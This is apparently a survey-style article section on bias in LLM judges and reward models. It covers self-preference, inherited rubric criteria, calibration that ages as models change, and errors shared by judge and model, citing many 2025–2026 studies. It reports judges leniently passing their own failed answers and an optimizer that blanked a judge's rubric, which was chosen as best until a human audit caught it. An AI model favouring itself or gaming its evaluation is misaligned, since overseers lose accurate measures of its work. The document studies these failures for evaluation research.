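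All five reward models had their highest correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B, including two built on Llama. The reward model built on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of 0.06 with Qwen3-8B's style, slightly lower than the 0.08 for a Llama-based model from the same developers. A reward model's preference for its own base can't explain these results. Fein and colleagues point to the large amount of Qwen, Llama and Gemma text in public preference data. Another possibility is that answers in Qwen2.5-7B's style were better, since the correlations don't separate style from quality.

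Shared ancestry can also be useful. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The nine reasonably accurate reward models that shared its lineage and training prompts raised the average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were more accurate on RewardBench 2 but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

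Those three were still distant relatives, because Tulu also descends from Llama 3.1 8B. Malik and colleagues left out reward models that split text into tokens differently, so they didn't test one from an unrelated family. A reward model may be better at guiding the training of a model that shares its starting point, but that doesn't justify using it to grade the finished model. The evidence that training worked came from separate benchmarks, not the reward models' scores.

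## Rubrics and examples taken from earlier models

Unlike a reward model, a rubric states its standard in words that people can read and dispute. Inherited preferences may still remain, because the criteria may come from an earlier model. A judge may also apply good criteria more leniently to some models than to others, although any competent judge should reach the same verdict on a criterion such as whether an answer contains a comma.

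### Where the criteria come from

Experts write some rubrics. For HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026). Few teams can afford this, so many have a language model write the criteria. The model may get only the question and work out what a good answer needs. It may also get sample answers and extract criteria from the steps that successful attempts share, or from the differences between a preferred answer and a rejected one. In mixed methods, a model drafts the criteria and experts correct them.

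A model that writes a rubric from the question alone will probably list points that it would make in its own answer, and a related model would tend to make the same ones. Chen, Han and colleagues cite the GER-Eval study, in which rubrics were consistent within one model but differed greatly between models. If the task alone determined the criteria, the models should have agreed more.

Sample answers bring in earlier models' habits more directly. Comparing two answers can only produce criteria on which they differ, so it misses anything that all the samples omit. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling for Open-ended Tasks* (2026) gives the model that writes the rubric the same answers that the rubric will grade. The model's instructions forbid criteria that repeat an answer, but the answers can still influence which topics the criteria cover.

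Experts can be influenced in the same way. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) reproduces a HealthBench rubric for a question from someone in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. The physicians' rubric deducts ten points if the answer recommends steam inhalation with eucalyptus or neem for a fever. A physician seems unlikely to have thought of this from the question alone, and had probably read an answer that suggested it. Penalising known faults is sensible, but it ties the rubric to the faults of the models available at the time. Experts wrote the criteria for *RubricBench* (2026) without seeing any answers, which prevents this and keeps their standards from shifting as they read.

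### Human-written and model-written rubrics compared

*RubricBench* contains 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human-written list of yes-or-no criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues report that replacing model-written rubrics with these lists improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%, and that giving the models more computation did not close the gap. They attribute the gap to model-written rubrics focusing on features such as format and length and neglecting unstated requirements, such as whether the task is feasible. However, the size of the gap is specific to this benchmark, because when building it they favoured pairs in which length or formatting pointed to the worse answer. A rubric that rewards those features would therefore do unusually badly.

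A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. *Rethinking Rubric Generation* found that GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with simple model-written ones, according to the survey. Norman and colleagues found higher accuracy for GPT-4o on the same benchmark, presumably with a different set-up, so the drop is more informative than either figure. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so the 42.9% could mean that the rubrics pointed the judge towards the wrong answer, or that they often led it to score both answers equally and the experimenters counted ties as errors.

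Near-ties are common. *Rubricon* (2026) ran six automated rubric-writing methods on the *RubricBench* pairs and discarded comparisons in which the two answers' scores differed by 0.10 or less. This removed 38% to 54% of the comparisons, depending on the method. The paper's results also suggest that the length of a rubric can depend more on its author than on the task. On four professional datasets, experts' rubrics averaged 7 to 31 criteria, depending on the dataset, while one automated method's rubrics averaged 20 to 22 on all four, although its prompt may have suggested a number.

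Dhole and Agichtein had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for 300 HealthBench questions using only the text of each question. When the model's rubrics were compared with the physicians' at a low similarity threshold, 56% of the criteria in each set had no counterpart in the other. A judge then scored the same answers with both sets of rubrics. The scores had a rank correlation of only 0.43, and the average was 0.37 with the physicians' rubrics but −0.04 with the model's.

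Dhole and Agichtein describe the model's rubrics as generic and underspecified, but their childbirth example also contains a simpler fault. In HealthBench, an answer loses points when it meets a criterion with a negative value, so these criteria should describe bad behaviour. Qwen gave negative values to five criteria that describe good behaviour, including −5 for "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". An answer that met all ten of Qwen's criteria would score zero, gaining 17 points and losing 17. One example can't show how often this happened, but if it was common, it would explain the negative average. Part of the gap between the two sets of rubrics would then come from an easily fixed mix-up, not from different medical priorities.

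The physicians' rubric for the same question also has a problem. It awards seven points for saying that light pressure may help in prolonged labour but deducts ten for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

Adding 20 randomly chosen physician-written rubrics for other questions to Qwen's prompt raised the correlation to 0.47. Choosing the 20 from similar questions raised it to as much as 0.55. Human examples therefore bring a model's rubrics closer to human ones, but the agreement remains moderate.

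Human-written rubrics are not always better than automated ones. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) tested rubrics for long research reports, including some made by its own method, which extracts points from a pool of sample reports and merges them into one list. Rubrics from this method won 70% of their head-to-head comparisons, against 40% for rubrics from another automated method and 28% for human-written ones. A pool of reports may well cover more of a topic than one expert remembers. But the rubric will lack any point that every report in the pool omits, and such omissions are more likely when a developer takes all the reports from one model family.

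Even experts may miss part of what makes an answer good when they break quality down into criteria. In JudgmentBench, a study of legal tasks that Chen, Han and colleagues cite, rubric scores had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the true order of quality, while direct comparisons of whole answers reached 0.91.

### Self-preference with explicit criteria

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests whether explicit criteria remove self-preference. The researchers had 12 models answer questions and judge each other's answers. They began with objective criteria, taken from the rules for 541 IFEval writing prompts and from 5,685 tests for 177 LiveCodeBench programming problems. They turned each rule and test into a yes-or-no criterion. The judge decided whether an answer met it, and a program determined the correct verdict.

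They then calculated

ratio = false-positive rate on the judge's own answers / average false-positive rate on unrelated models' answers

Here the false-positive rate is the share of failed criteria that the judge marks as met. If a judge passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with everyone gets a ratio of 1. The table shows nine of the 12 judges, with a separate measure for HealthBench in the last column:

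| Judge | IFEval ratio | LiveCodeBench ratio | Shift in its own HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | +4.6 points |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | +0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | −1.1 |
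| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | +10.9 |

The paper's best-known finding is that a judge can be more than 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the judge wrote the answer itself. This was true of six of the 12 judges on LiveCodeBench. On IFEval, no judge reached 50%, and only two were clearly more likely to make this error on their own answers. Self-preference was much weaker when judges used explicit criteria than when they chose the better of two answers, but no weaker than when they gave a single overall score.

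GPT-5's ratio of 20 means that it wrongly passed its own failures 20 times as often as other models' failures, not that it inflated its own score twentyfold. It was right about 97% of all the LiveCodeBench criteria, so it must have passed very few of the other models' failures. If it passed 1% of those and 20% of its own, and its programs failed one test in ten, the extra passes would raise its score by only two points.

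For the same reason, a better judge can have a worse ratio. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92% when the researchers set its reasoning effort to low, and its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56. Higher effort made little further difference. This could happen if reasoning removes most of a judge's errors about other models' answers but a smaller share of its errors about its own.

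Some of the effect may not be a preference, because a model that misunderstands a programming problem when writing code may misunderstand it again when grading the code. Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's mistakes were simply harder to spot by grouping answers according to how accurately all 12 judges graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups but fell to zero in the easiest group. This grouping controls for how hard an answer is to judge on average, but not for a misunderstanding peculiar to GPT-5. GPT-oss-120B was also more lenient towards GPT-5's failures (a ratio of 9.0) than towards its own (6.0), which a shared misunderstanding could explain more easily than a preference for its own text.

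Other results fit self-recognition better. Among the nine open models, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 1.88 for answers that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it failed to identify. The ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable, so predictable text, the explanation favoured by Wataoka and colleagues, did not fully account for the results.

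### Medical criteria

No program can check whether a verdict on HealthBench is correct, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of a panel of five models, one from each family, as the reference. They measured how far each judge's scores differed from the panel's, then subtracted the judge's average difference to remove general leniency. The widely quoted shift of "up to 10 points" comes from Gemma 3 4B, the weakest judge, which agreed with the panel on only 71% of criteria. GPT-5 added 4.6 points to its own score, enough to change its rank among close competitors. Five of the 12 judges gave themselves slightly lower scores by this measure, although the paper describes a clear pattern of judges favouring themselves.

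GPT-5 may also have been right in some of its disagreements with the panel. In a separate comparison with physicians' judgments, it did about as well as the panel members that the researchers tested. But the panel included GPT-oss-120B, which could have hidden some of GPT-5's bias. Removing GPT-oss-120B raised GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench from 1.54 to about 1.67.

Self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe bad behaviour and for those about communication or emergency referrals. It was weaker for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to check. Replacing vague criteria with checkable ones can therefore reduce the problem, but much of what matters in a medical conversation is hard to put in that form.

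*Who judges the judges?* found no self-preference when four small models graded answers with legal and ethical checklists. On average, no model scored its own answers higher than the others' answers. This comparison is the row difference used in the study of four model families, and it reflects both a judge's bias and the quality of its answers. Phi-4-mini, for example, gave its own answers the lowest scores relative to the others', but its answers also had the lowest average score of the four, so they may have been weaker.

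### Predicting the verdict from the criterion

The text of a criterion can also help predict the judge's verdict without the answer being graded. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used criteria from HealthBench and a set of research questions to train a small classifier to predict, from the text of each criterion alone, whether a Qwen2.5-7B judge would mark it as met. The classifier did better than chance, with scores above 0.8 in some cases, even after the researchers allowed for the unequal numbers of met and unmet criteria.

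A criterion's wording would predict the result even with a perfect judge, because most answers will meet a criterion that asks for a polite tone and few will meet one that asks for a particular drug dose. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty could explain the association, and they add two tests that are more informative.

In the first test, another model wrote one answer to satisfy a criterion and one to violate it. The judge gave the expected pair of verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 cases. In the second test, the answer stayed the same and the model reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict then changed in 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama.

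The first result means that the share of good answers this judge passes can exceed the share of bad answers it passes by at most 37.7 percentage points, because only pairs in which it passes the good answer and fails the bad one add to that difference. By the formula for reported scores, a real ten-point improvement would show up as less than four points. The true limit may be higher, since a small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the answers and some may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended. The judge is also a small model from 2024, and stronger judges would probably do better.

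### Reference answers and few-shot examples

Examples show a standard without stating it, so the judge must work out which of their features matter. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a judge relies on the wrong features. They took 1,056 pairs of better and worse answers and had a model write a reference answer and a rubric for each question. Another model, told to preserve the meaning, then rewrote each worse answer to share features with the reference or the rubric.

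A reference answer raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 69.2% to 74.0% on the original pairs but lowered it by 1.7 points on the rewritten pairs. Rubrics helped less on the original pairs, changing the accuracy of six judges by between −0.3 and +3.3 points. Li, Wang and colleagues also found that judges with a rubric tended to overlook qualities it didn't mention.

The rewriting was deliberate, but ordinary training could have a similar effect. If a developer takes reference answers from an earlier model and then tests a newer model trained on the earlier model's outputs, the newer model's bad answers may already resemble the references.

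Few-shot examples can also help one judge and not another. In *Who judges the judges?*, five examples per criterion helped Gemma 3 4B most, followed by Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B, while Qwen3 1.7B's gains and losses on different criteria cancelled out.

With examples, Qwen's agreement with the labels rose by 44 points, from 42%, on prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. Judges in the study often confused an answer that described such an attack with one that obeyed it, and the examples may have made the difference clear. Qwen's agreement fell by 30 points, from 70%, on human oversight, which includes whether an answer leaves important decisions to a qualified person. The paper suggests that the examples anchored its verdicts. Qwen was unusually sensitive to its prompt in any case. Reversing the order of the checklist questions had lowered its agreement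 on prompt injection by 14 points.

The other three judges' gains may come partly from being tested on cases they had already seen as examples. The corpus had 49 cases. Five examples for each of the five criteria would use 25 of them and leave 24 for testing, but the experiment tested the judges on 44. Unless the examples came from elsewhere, many of them must also have been test cases.

### A code benchmark labelled mostly by a model

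*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) most clearly shows the hazards of a small set of human examples. It describes a benchmark of 54 code directories. Senior engineers scored 15 of them on a five-point scale and settled disagreements by consensus. The developers then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and had it label the other 39. Wahi discloses this and explains that the alternative was to have no benchmark.

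The team also calibrated a judge on the 15 directories. It gave exactly the same score as the engineers on 80% of them, but matched only 51.9% of the labels on all 54. These percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54. If the 12 matches are among the 28, the judge matched 16 of the 39 model-written labels, or 41%. (One passage puts the tuning subset at ten directories, in which case it matched 20 of the other 44, or 45%.)

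Wahi attributes the drop to the developers overfitting the judge's prompt to peculiarities of the 15 directories, which is probably part of the reason. Chance matters too, since 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 52% and 96%. The source of the labels also changed, so a mismatch on the 39 directories could mean that either the judge or the labelling model was wrong. The labelling model's average error of 0.3 is probably an underestimate for new code, because the developers tuned that model on the same 15 directories.

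The matches are also ambiguous. All the judges and agents in Wahi's experiments belonged to one model family. If the labelling model did too, some of its agreement with the judge could come from a shared standard for good code that the engineers would have rejected.

Rewriting the rubric did not improve the judge's agreement with the 54 labels. Over six rounds of calibration, the judge matched 25, 24, 25, 24, 23 and 28 of them. The second to fifth rounds added stricter definitions, caps on the scores of code with known defects, and instructions to verify each step. In the sixth, the rubric stayed the same, but the judge had to write its reasons before its score. Repeating an unchanged test typically moved the result by no more than one case, so the last gain, of five directories, may be real, though small.

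In an early prototype, the model that revised the judge's prompt replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable scores, so the grading software filled in a 3 for every score. Because most labels were closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the empty rubric as the best version so far. Only a human audit caught the mistake.

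## Judges calibrated on older models and applied to newer ones

A judge with no preference for any model can still misgrade a new one, because the new model may write kinds of answer that were rare when developers calibrated the judge. The judge makes the same errors on every new model whose answers have changed in the same way, including a competitor's, whereas a judge with a family preference overrates models from its own family, old or new.

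The judge from the earlier example accepts 95% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. Suppose it accepted only 20% of the older models' bad answers during calibration, and the rate rose to 40% because the new model's mistakes are harder to spot. If 70% of each model's answers are good, the new model scores 78.5%, as before, but an older model scored 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 72.5%.

The developer would see a six-point improvement that did not happen. An outdated calibration can also make a new model look worse. If the judge still accepted 20% of the bad answers but only 85% of the good ones, perhaps because some good answers used unfamiliar methods, the new model would score 65.5%.

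### The shelf-life study

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from one group of models and tested them on answers from another. On DeepScaleR, a set of competition mathematics problems, four models answered correctly 17–26% of the time and five others 42–50%. They treated the weaker group as older models and the stronger group as newer ones, which roughly matches the models' release dates.

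Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer by the same model, so favouring one model over another could not affect the result. The answers came from models outside the judge's family. A judge got credit only if it chose the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

The researchers trained three judges in three ways, using verdicts and explanations written by GPT-4o. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learned to imitate GPT-4o's correct verdicts. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learned to make correct verdicts more probable relative to incorrect ones. The third method combined SFT and DPO.

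Let J_old be a judge trained on the older models' answers and J_new one trained on the newer models' answers. Three of the study's measures are then:

- **Future-proofing:** J_old's accuracy on newer answers − J_old's accuracy on older answers
- **Refresh advantage:** J_new's accuracy on newer answers − J_old's accuracy on newer answers
- **Backward compatibility:** J_new's accuracy on older answers − J_old's accuracy on older answers

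The table gives the results in percentage points for DeepScaleR problems that the judges had not seen in training:

| Judge and recipe | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
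| Ministral 8B, both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B, both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |
| Average | −3.6 | +4.1 | −1.1 |

All nine judges trained on older answers were less accurate on newer ones, but this drop alone is poor evidence that the judges had become outdated. The three models they were trained from were also less accurate on the newer answers before any judge training, by 2.7 to 4.7 points (3.5 on average). This is probably because a stronger model's wrong answers are harder to tell from its right ones.

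The refresh advantage is better evidence, because both judges grade the same answers. But newer answers might be better training material regardless of which answers the judge grades. Let g be this general benefit and m the benefit of training a judge on the same kind of answers it will grade. The refresh advantage is then g + m, and backward compatibility is g − m. The averages give g ≈ 1.5 and m ≈ 2.6, so ageing in the strict sense lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge, the same calculation gives a drop of about one point.

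Judges trained on newer models' answers were 1.1 points less accurate on older models' answers than judges trained on those older answers. The gap was 4.1 points when judges trained on older answers graded newer ones. A developer can therefore replace an old judge with a retrained one and lose little accuracy when grading older models.

These figures can't show whether a new model's score would be inflated, as in the example above. The judges had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, which doesn't produce a pass rate.

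Singh and colleagues also gave older DPO judges extra training on newer answers, and concluded that this offers a better balance than training on either group alone. Their accuracy figures support this only weakly. On newer answers, the three judges scored 33.9%, 54.9% and 65.4% before the extra training and 37.2%, 54.8% and 66.1% after it. Judges trained only on newer answers scored 40.9%, 59.2% and 69.7%. The extra training was a single pass through the data, compared with three passes for the other judges, so more passes might have improved the results.

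New questions could affect a judge's accuracy more than new models do. The best judge, Mistral Small 24B trained with both methods on newer answers, scored 81.3% on new answers to questions from its training set and 71.1% on questions it had never seen. A team that tests its judge only on new answers to old questions will overestimate its accuracy on new questions.

### Reward models during training

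A reward model can become outdated within a single training run. Developers usually fit it to answers from the starting version of the model they want to train. Each update changes that model's answers, so they gradually become less like the ones the reward model learned from. This would happen even if the model never learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues measured how much the source of the answers matters. They planned to train a small language model, Pythia 2.8B, and built five reward models for it. The pairs of answers used to train the reward models came from Pythia itself, from a public collection of other models' answers, or from a mixture of the two. A stronger reward model labeled all the pairs.

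| Share of training pairs written by Pythia | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Public benchmarks encourage developers to choose a reward model by its accuracy on other models' answers. A developer who did so here would pick the one in the last row, which was the least accurate on Pythia's answers. Drawing a quarter of the pairs from other models, as in the second row, lowered accuracy on Pythia's answers by only 0.4 points and raised it on the other models' answers by 10.2 points. The experiment varied which model produced the answers, not when they were produced, but a model late in training also differs from the one that supplied the reward model's data.

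Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks two answers correctly, but training also depends on how far apart their scores are. Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a model is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. The spread of scores depends on the model being trained, so a reward model that clearly separates one model's answers may hardly separate another's, which makes it less useful for training the second model.

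### Retraining the reward model

Labelling more of the starting model's answers won't necessarily keep a judge accurate as the model changes. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama show that the problem can remain even with unlimited data, because a reward model can only approximate human preferences. In the same way, a straight line fitted to the left half of a curve will miss the right half, however many points on the left are used to fit it.

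Their remedy is to refit the reward model to the old labelled pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current model would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

w = [π_now(winner) × π_now(loser)] / [π_start(winner) × π_start(loser)]

where π is the probability that the current or starting model gives to an answer. If the current model is three times as likely as the starting model to write the winning answer and half as likely to write the losing one, the pair counts 1.5 times. This needs no new answers or labels.

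The method improved results in tests on summarisation and chat. Pythia 1B's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time with the method, compared with 62.9% after standard training. The larger reward model that supplied the training labels also judged these comparisons, so the result shows closer agreement with that model, but not necessarily with people.

The weights probably did not cause much of the improvement. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so raw weights can become enormous and let a few pairs dominate. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. The refitted reward model must therefore have been close to one trained without weights.

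They also changed how training penalises a model for moving away from its starting version. Standard training applies this penalty because the reward model is most reliable near that version. After each stage, they measured the distance from the latest version instead. In a test with one run per method, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, and moving the reference point without refitting the reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after one refit and 71.7% after two, so most of the gain after the first refit came from letting the model move further rather than from a better reward model.

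Huang, Xia and colleagues update the reward model throughout training in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026). Fully retraining the reward model at every step would take too much compute, so they give it internal activations from the model being trained and adjust only a small part of it. They report that this raised win rates on a chat benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 points. But each update treats the answer the reward model currently scores highest as the winner and the lowest as the loser, so if it has ranked those two answers wrongly, the update reinforces the mistake.

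Training a judge on labelled answers from the model it will grade avoids this problem. For *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen3-1.7B, the model they wanted to train, and had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, label them as correct or incorrect. They then trained Qwen3-32B as a judge on 18,774 of these examples. Using this judge for rewards produced better results than using judges trained on other models' answers, or GPT-OSS-120B prompted to act as the judge. The judge also had to be considerably stronger than the model it was training. Its examples still came from the starting version of that model, so the judge could become outdated as the model changed during training.

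### A calibration that held up

One recent result seems to contradict the others. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated a judge on answers by four older models and found that it stayed fairly accurate on a new one throughout training. The judge, built on Qwen3.8-27B, gives the probability p that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The researchers adjusted this probability with two numbers, a and b:

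r = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

The calibration parameters a and b were fitted to 1,024 labelled answers by Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Their values were 1.036 and −0.556, so a raw probability of 80% became about 71%. The judge was then frozen and used to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps.

The judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the true share of correct answers throughout the run. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and the share of answers that were correct, was 0.074. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when an answer key supplied the rewards.

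The judge's strength is probably one reason. It had about 15 times as many parameters as the model it graded and came from a later generation, so only its calibration data was old. In contrast, a developer who grades its newest model with a judge built on the previous one is using a judge older than the model it grades.

Another likely reason is that the calibration changed only two numbers. These can make a judge stricter or less confident, but they can't store the habits of four particular models, whereas the weights of the judges in the shelf-life study could. A comparison in the same experiment supports both explanations. The researchers also calibrated probabilities read directly from the unmodified Qwen3.8-27B, using the same 1,024 answers. This judge was less accurate, with a calibration error of 0.141, but it didn't overrate the new model either.

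The subject matter can't be the whole explanation, since the shelf-life study also used mathematics. The short run may have helped, because the model may not have changed much in 100 steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each experiment only once, so they can't separate these causes.

The calibration failed when the problems changed. In a second run, the same model trained only on problems it usually got wrong. The judge's average score was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct.

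A change in the share of correct answers could explain much of this. In the calibration set, 36% of the answers were correct. If that share falls to 17% while the judge's scores for right and wrong answers keep the same distributions, Bayes' rule implies that an answer scored at 50% has about a 27% chance of being correct. The same reasoning could also explain why the judge's scores were slightly too low in the first run, where the model could solve most of the problems and the share of correct answers was probably well above 36%.

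The calibration also transferred poorly to programming, even on answers from the same benchmark collection as the calibration data. When the judge's raw probability was above 90%, the code was correct only 74% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge that reads code without running it can't detect every case in which the code will fail. Calibrating on newer answers could lower the judge's confidence, but it wouldn't help the judge identify which programs fail.

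## Errors that judge and model share

A judge may miss a bug in a program because it would have written the same bug. A shared blind spot is a kind of error that the evaluated model makes and the judge misses because both are prone to it. It can occur without favouritism, since the judge would accept the same mistake from any other model.

Suppose a judge grades 100 multiple-choice questions by answering each one itself and accepting the model's answer whenever it matches. The model is right on 70 questions and the judge on 75. All 25 of the judge's errors are on questions the model also gets wrong, and on 15 of those the judge picks the same wrong option as the model.

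| Questions | Model's answer | Judge's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Right | Right | Accept |
| 5 | Wrong | Right | Reject |
| 15 | Wrong | Same wrong option | Accept |
| 10 | Wrong | Different wrong option | Reject |

The judge reports an accuracy of 85%, which is 15 points too high, although it knows the subject better than the model does.

A second model might also be right on 70 questions but make errors that are independent of the judge's. If each question has four options and the wrong ones are equally likely, the judge would accept about 52.5 of this model's right answers and 2.5 of its wrong ones, for a score of 55%. The two models are equally accurate and the judge applies the same rule to both, but their scores differ by 30 points.

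### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the other, run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%.

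Models that err independently can still agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If every model that errs picks among three wrong options with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, two otherwise independent models will agree 54% of the time when both err (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). Some of the 60% therefore probably reflects tempting options rather than anything peculiar to the models. Kuai and colleagues designed their second index to remove this effect. The cause makes no difference to the accuracy of a score, however, because a judge that mistakes a tempting option for the right answer will mark it correct.

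Kim and colleagues also estimated which features of a pair of models go with higher agreement. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. They also estimated that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 5 points more often than two average models on Hugging Face, and 13.5 points more often on Helm. A shared developer added only 2.2 points on Helm, so two strong models from different companies would typically share more of their errors there than two average models from the same company.

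Models from different developers can also make very similar errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models.

To see how shared errors affect scores, the researchers then used the answers of the most accurate model from each developer on Helm as the answer key, as in the example above. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. It underrated more accurate models, because it can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong. In the example, a model that answered all 100 questions correctly would score 75%.

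The overrating is a sign of shared errors. If the errors were independent, a judge of this kind would underrate every model that does better than guessing, because it would reject more right answers than it accepted wrong ones. Part of the overlap may come from hard questions that most models get wrong. Unlike real judges, the judge in the experiment does not read the answer before deciding. A good explanation might lead a judge to the right answer, and a plausible wrong one might mislead it further.

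### A similarity measure that corrects for accuracy

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because accurate models agree on most questions anyway. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for this with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

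CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For a single question, observed agreement is the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over all the options o, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to each option. The measure uses the average over all questions. Expected agreement is

a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The formula treats independent models as spreading the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and positive values mean that they agree more.

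In the example, suppose the judge and the model each put all their probability on one option. Observed agreement is 0.85 and expected agreement is 0.55, which are also the scores the judge gave the two models. CAPA is 0.30 / 0.45, or 0.67. Error consistency, an older measure, would give 0.875 because it counts the ten questions with different wrong answers as agreement.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges give higher scores to models that are similar to them. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges, and had the judges mark the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Scores rose with similarity for every judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is expected,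 because accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B, one of the strongest judges, had the lowest.

For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Shared errors would produce this reversal, but so would a preference for the way Qwen models write. CAPA does not measure style directly, because it uses only the models' choices of options, but models that make the same mistakes may also write alike. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. To establish a cause, they would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which they describe as an open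 problem.

One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average similarity to models from other developers in its group. Its most worrying result is that similarity increased with accuracy on both sets of questions. A judge built on a better model will make fewer errors, but the evaluated model may share a larger proportion of the remaining errors.

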